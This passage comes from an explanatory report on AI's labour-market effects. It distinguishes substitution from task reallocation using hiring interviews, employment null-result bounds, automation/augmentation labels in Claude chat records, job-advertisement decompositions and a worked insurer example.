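| Substitution offset by sales | 3.8 | 1,053 | 0 | 0 | Manager replaces them |
| Delayed substitution | 3.8 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | Manager leaves the posts empty |

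The time spent per claim alone distinguishes "no real saving" from the other three. Researchers would need to measure it with a trial or software records, because people misjudge their own speed. The number of claims then distinguishes higher sales from reallocation and delayed substitution. Revenue is a worse guide, because prices may have fallen too.

Reallocation and delayed substitution are the hardest pair to tell apart. Researchers would need to know how staff spend the 200 freed hours and whether the manager would pay somebody to do that work. A time diary may not be enough, because people with spare time usually find something to do. The best evidence is whether the manager replaces the next few people who leave.

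Managers may not know which explanation is true either. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes an executive whose staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. The executive can't distinguish these hidden savings from no savings.

The effect on jobs also depends on why sales rose. If lower prices attracted the extra 53 claims, AI hasn't reduced employment in the department. But if those claims would have come anyway, the department would have needed about 105 people without AI, so AI has reduced employment by about five jobs even though headcount hasn't changed. To find out which happened, researchers would have to compare the department's sales with those of similar companies that don't use AI.

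Growing without hiring seems to be common among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position. About a third of the hiring reductions came from not replacing people who resigned, while most came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed.

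Task reallocation was happening too. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) quotes, in its headline, a description of moving jobs towards "the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish".

These interviews are useful for showing how companies cut hiring, but not for estimating how many do. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic chose the companies for their variety. All of them also buy Anthropic's product. Their statements about hiring depend on guesses about what they would have done without AI. One start-up said it would otherwise need four times as many employees, but with four times the wage bill it might never have found investors.

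### How much displacement the null results allow

Several studies have found no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI. Meng and Chen ask how much of the time AI saves could have turned into lost employment without these studies detecting it. As a benchmark, they use the case in which all the saved hours become lost employment.

Their main calculation re-estimates a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using the Current Population Survey:

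1. They estimate how employment changed in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones between early 2022 and early 2026. It rose by about 1.3%, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 5% to a rise of nearly 8%.
2. They estimate how much more the exposed occupations use AI. They assume that AI hours are proportional to an occupation's exposure score, and scale the scores to match average use in the national time-use survey. An occupation that scores 10 percentage points higher then uses AI for 4.6 points more of its working hours.
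3. They define q as the employment response per unit of AI time: change in the logarithm of employment = −q × share of hours worked with AI.
4. They find the largest q that is compatible with the employment interval, which is 0.39.
5. They calculate what q would be under full conversion. Workers report that an hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours, so q would be 0.36.

Suppose people in one occupation use AI for 15% of their hours and people in another for 3%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Under full conversion, employment in the first occupation should fall by about 4.3% relative to the second (0.36 × 12). The data are consistent with a fall as large as about 4.7% (0.39 × 12). Meng and Chen's interval extends to 5% because the groups they compare differ slightly more in AI use.

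The share of saved time that became lost employment could therefore be anything from zero to about 108% (0.39/0.36). The data are compatible with all of the saved time becoming lost employment and equally with no job losses, and the central estimate is a small rise in employment, so this comparison can't separate substitution from reallocation.

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is narrow enough that small changes to the method can change the conclusion. When Meng and Chen adjusted for employment trends from before the pandemic, the upper limit ranged from 0.37 to 0.39. An earlier version of one adjusted estimate excluded full conversion, but the estimate no longer did so once they increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million. A second comparison, based on a study by Chandar, is less precise and allows a response of up to 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35.

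The calculation also depends on strong assumptions:

- AI use is proportional to the exposure score.
- Each hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation.
- Nothing else that is related to exposure, such as interest rates, changed employment over the period.
- AI in one occupation doesn't affect employment in another.
- The people in the time-use survey are comparable with those in the employment data.

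Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made several choices, including which occupations to include, after seeing the results.

The first assumption may be badly wrong. Across 22 broad occupational groups, AI use rises with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as assumed, although this estimate is very imprecise. If this also held for individual occupations, the 12-point difference in the example would shrink to about 3 points. Full conversion would then imply a relative fall of only 1%, which is too small for the comparison to detect.

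Job changes could instead make the measured gap overstate the loss, if people who lose exposed jobs move into less exposed occupations. Full conversion would then be easier to rule out than the calculation suggests.

More AI use would make the same method far more informative. If the difference in AI use between the two occupations grew from 12 to 36 points and each AI hour still saved as much time, full conversion would mean a fall of about 12%. An estimate near zero with an interval as wide as today's would clearly rule that out. Meng and Chen recommend that organisations tracking employment also publish AI hours by occupation, so that researchers don't have to infer them from exposure scores.

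### Automation and augmentation in chat records

Some researchers try to predict job losses from how people use AI, often using Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. Anthropic (2026) sorts these conversations into five types. Two count as automation and three as augmentation, in which AI helps a person do the task.

| Type | What the user does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation |
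| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes | Automation |
| Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |

Researchers then add up the conversations about each task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives the whole task whichever label covers more of its conversations. Using statistical analysis to quantify risk, for example, is labeled augmentation because 57% of conversations fit that label and 36% fit automation. Another task gets the same label with a split of 48.2% to 47.9%.

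The results also depend on how researchers group the five types. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reports that 79% of interactions are augmentation, and treats this as evidence against the idea that AI is a "job killer". But it counts feedback loops, 32.5% of interactions, as augmentation. Anthropic counts them as automation, which would bring automation's share to about 54%.

The balance between automation and augmentation also varies by product. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found a nearly even split between the two in conversations on Claude's website. When businesses built Claude into their own software, 77% of the records showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the typical session in its coding tool, Claude Code, takes one prompt. An employer's need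 for writers presumably doesn't depend on which of these products the writers use.

The shares can also shift for reasons unrelated to jobs. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had overtaken automation on the website, by 52% to 45%, during a period when it added features such as file creation. PPC Land attributes a later drop in automation among business users to a change in how Anthropic classified their workflows.

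Even a perfectly accurate label would be little help in predicting whether a job will shrink, because it describes only how a person and AI divide one task. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) defines displacement as the net fall in demand for labour after substitution and productivity effects, and chat records measure neither effect. If everyone in the department of 100 saves two hours a week by working on drafts with AI, every conversation counts as augmentation, but the manager can still reduce headcount to 95. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts AI assistance as augmentation only if it "still reduces human labor input".

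People can delegate a task to AI and keep their jobs. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) models programmers who let an AI agent write the code but still decide what the code should do and check the result. If nobody would have written that code without AI, the agent hasn't taken over anyone's work.

The job at risk may also belong to someone other than the person using AI. Neely describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Someone reading the chat records would see the executives' questions but couldn't tell that the company had decided not to hire analysts.

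This may help explain why, in Anthropic's June report, the Claude users who automated most were the most hopeful about AI's effect on their pay and their chances of finding a new job. The report linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Enthusiasm for AI could also explain both the automation and the optimism, and the sample isn't representative of workers in general. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

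The labels may still help predict what happens to large groups of workers. In ADP's payroll data, young workers had weaker employment growth in occupations where Claude use was more automated. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* cites a study by Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia in which demand fell in occupations prone to automation and rose in those prone to augmentation. These are average differences between occupations, so they don't show that delegating a particular task to AI will put someone out of work.

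### Changes between jobs and within jobs

Job advertisements offer another way to look for reallocation, because they describe the tasks employers want done. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* analysed about 9.4 million American advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. One AI model listed the tasks in each advertisement, and another rated those tasks using much the same test as Eloundou and colleagues, giving each advertisement its own exposure score.

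The average score can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they advertise. Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, with a score of 0.60, and half are for nurses, with a score of 0.20. The average is 0.40. Later, only 45% are for analysts, whose score has fallen to 0.56, and the average is 0.362. The change of −0.038 has three parts:

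- The shift from analysts to nurses lowers the average by 0.020.
- The change in analysts' tasks lowers it by another 0.020.
- The two changes overlap, which adds back 0.002, because the change in tasks now applies to fewer analysts.

From the third quarter of 2023, shifts between jobs accounted for 52% of the measured change in exposure since 2021, changes within jobs for 39.5%, and the overlap for 8.5%. These percentages show the size of each part, not whether it raised or lowered exposure. Employers therefore seem to have changed both which jobs they advertise and what those jobs involve.

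The 52% is a share of a small change in average exposure, which fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards. It is not the share of jobs lost to AI, because the study measures shares of advertisements, not numbers of jobs. In the example, if analyst advertisements stayed at 500 and nurse advertisements rose from 500 to 611, the analysts' share would fall from 50% to 45% without any analyst losing out.

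The study calls shifts between jobs "hiring reallocation", although some of them may be substitution as defined here. Changes within jobs are closer to task reallocation, because they suggest employers want people to spend less time on work AI can do. But an employer can change a job's tasks and also hire fewer people to do it. Job advertisements also don't describe what existing staff do.

The study also can't establish that AI caused these changes. Among senior jobs, the shift away from exposed work began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Changes within jobs fit the timing of AI better, because they stayed close to zero until the third quarter of 2023 and then grew. They were also about as large when the researchers compared jobs only within the same industry, so a decline in technology or finance hiring doesn't explain them.

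For junior jobs, 60% of the measured change came from shifts between jobs, 18% from changes within them, and 22% from the overlap between the two. Graduates may therefore face a different mix of openings and different tasks in each, but these figures don't measure whether there are fewer openings in total.

### Substitution at one level, reallocation at another

The same event can look like substitution or reallocation depending on whether researchers study tasks, workers, firms, occupations or the whole economy.

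Suppose an insurer employs 40 lawyers and pays an outside company to review contracts. Ten people at that company spend 400 hours a week on the work. AI then saves each of the insurer's lawyers two hours a week on drafting and cuts the time for contract review from 400 hours a week to 80. The lawyers use the 80 hours they save each week to take over the reviews. The insurer cancels the outside contract, and the ten reviewers lose their jobs. After a few months, all ten find work in other occupations.

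| Level | What researchers would find | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | AI does most of the contract review | Substitution |
| Worker | Lawyers draft less, review more and work the same hours | Task reallocation |
| Insurer | The same 40 lawyers as before | Task reallocation |
| Outside company | Ten fewer reviewers | Substitution |
| Occupation | Ten fewer jobs reviewing contracts | Substitution |
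| Economy | The same number of people in work | Movement between jobs |

A time-use survey of the insurer's lawyers would correctly find that they spend their saved time on other tasks, as most Danish users said they did. But it would not show that people at the outside company used to do those tasks. A comparison of adopting firms would also miss this loss of work if it included the insurer but not the outside company.

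Huxiu reports that nine of the 58 Anthropic customers had made this kind of change, cutting spending on outside providers of services such as software development, customer support and legal work. According to Faisal, contractors were affected first, especially those abroad. If the ten reviewers worked in another country, their lost jobs would not appear in American employment statistics.

For employees at Anthropic, AI has meant task reallocation. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that output per person rose as staff adopted AI agents, and that people took on new work monitoring those agents. This work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' activity, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the typical employee also spends 20% more time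 in meetings than a year earlier.

Hiring looks more like substitution. The junior share of new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. But a falling share doesn't have to mean fewer juniors. If Anthropic's technical staff grew from 100 to 150, the number of juniors would stay at 21.

Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that employees didn't adopt agents at random times, so other changes could explain some of the rise in output. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing because it came out shortly before an expected stock-market listing.

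Most research on AI and employment studies occupations or industries because, as Brookings points out, those are the data available. But people in the same occupation can do different tasks. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) cites evidence that estimates of automation risk shrink substantially when researchers account for these differences. To follow a case like the insurer's from start to finish, researchers would need the lawyers' working hours, the insurer's payments to suppliers, the outside company's payroll and the reviewers' later employment records.
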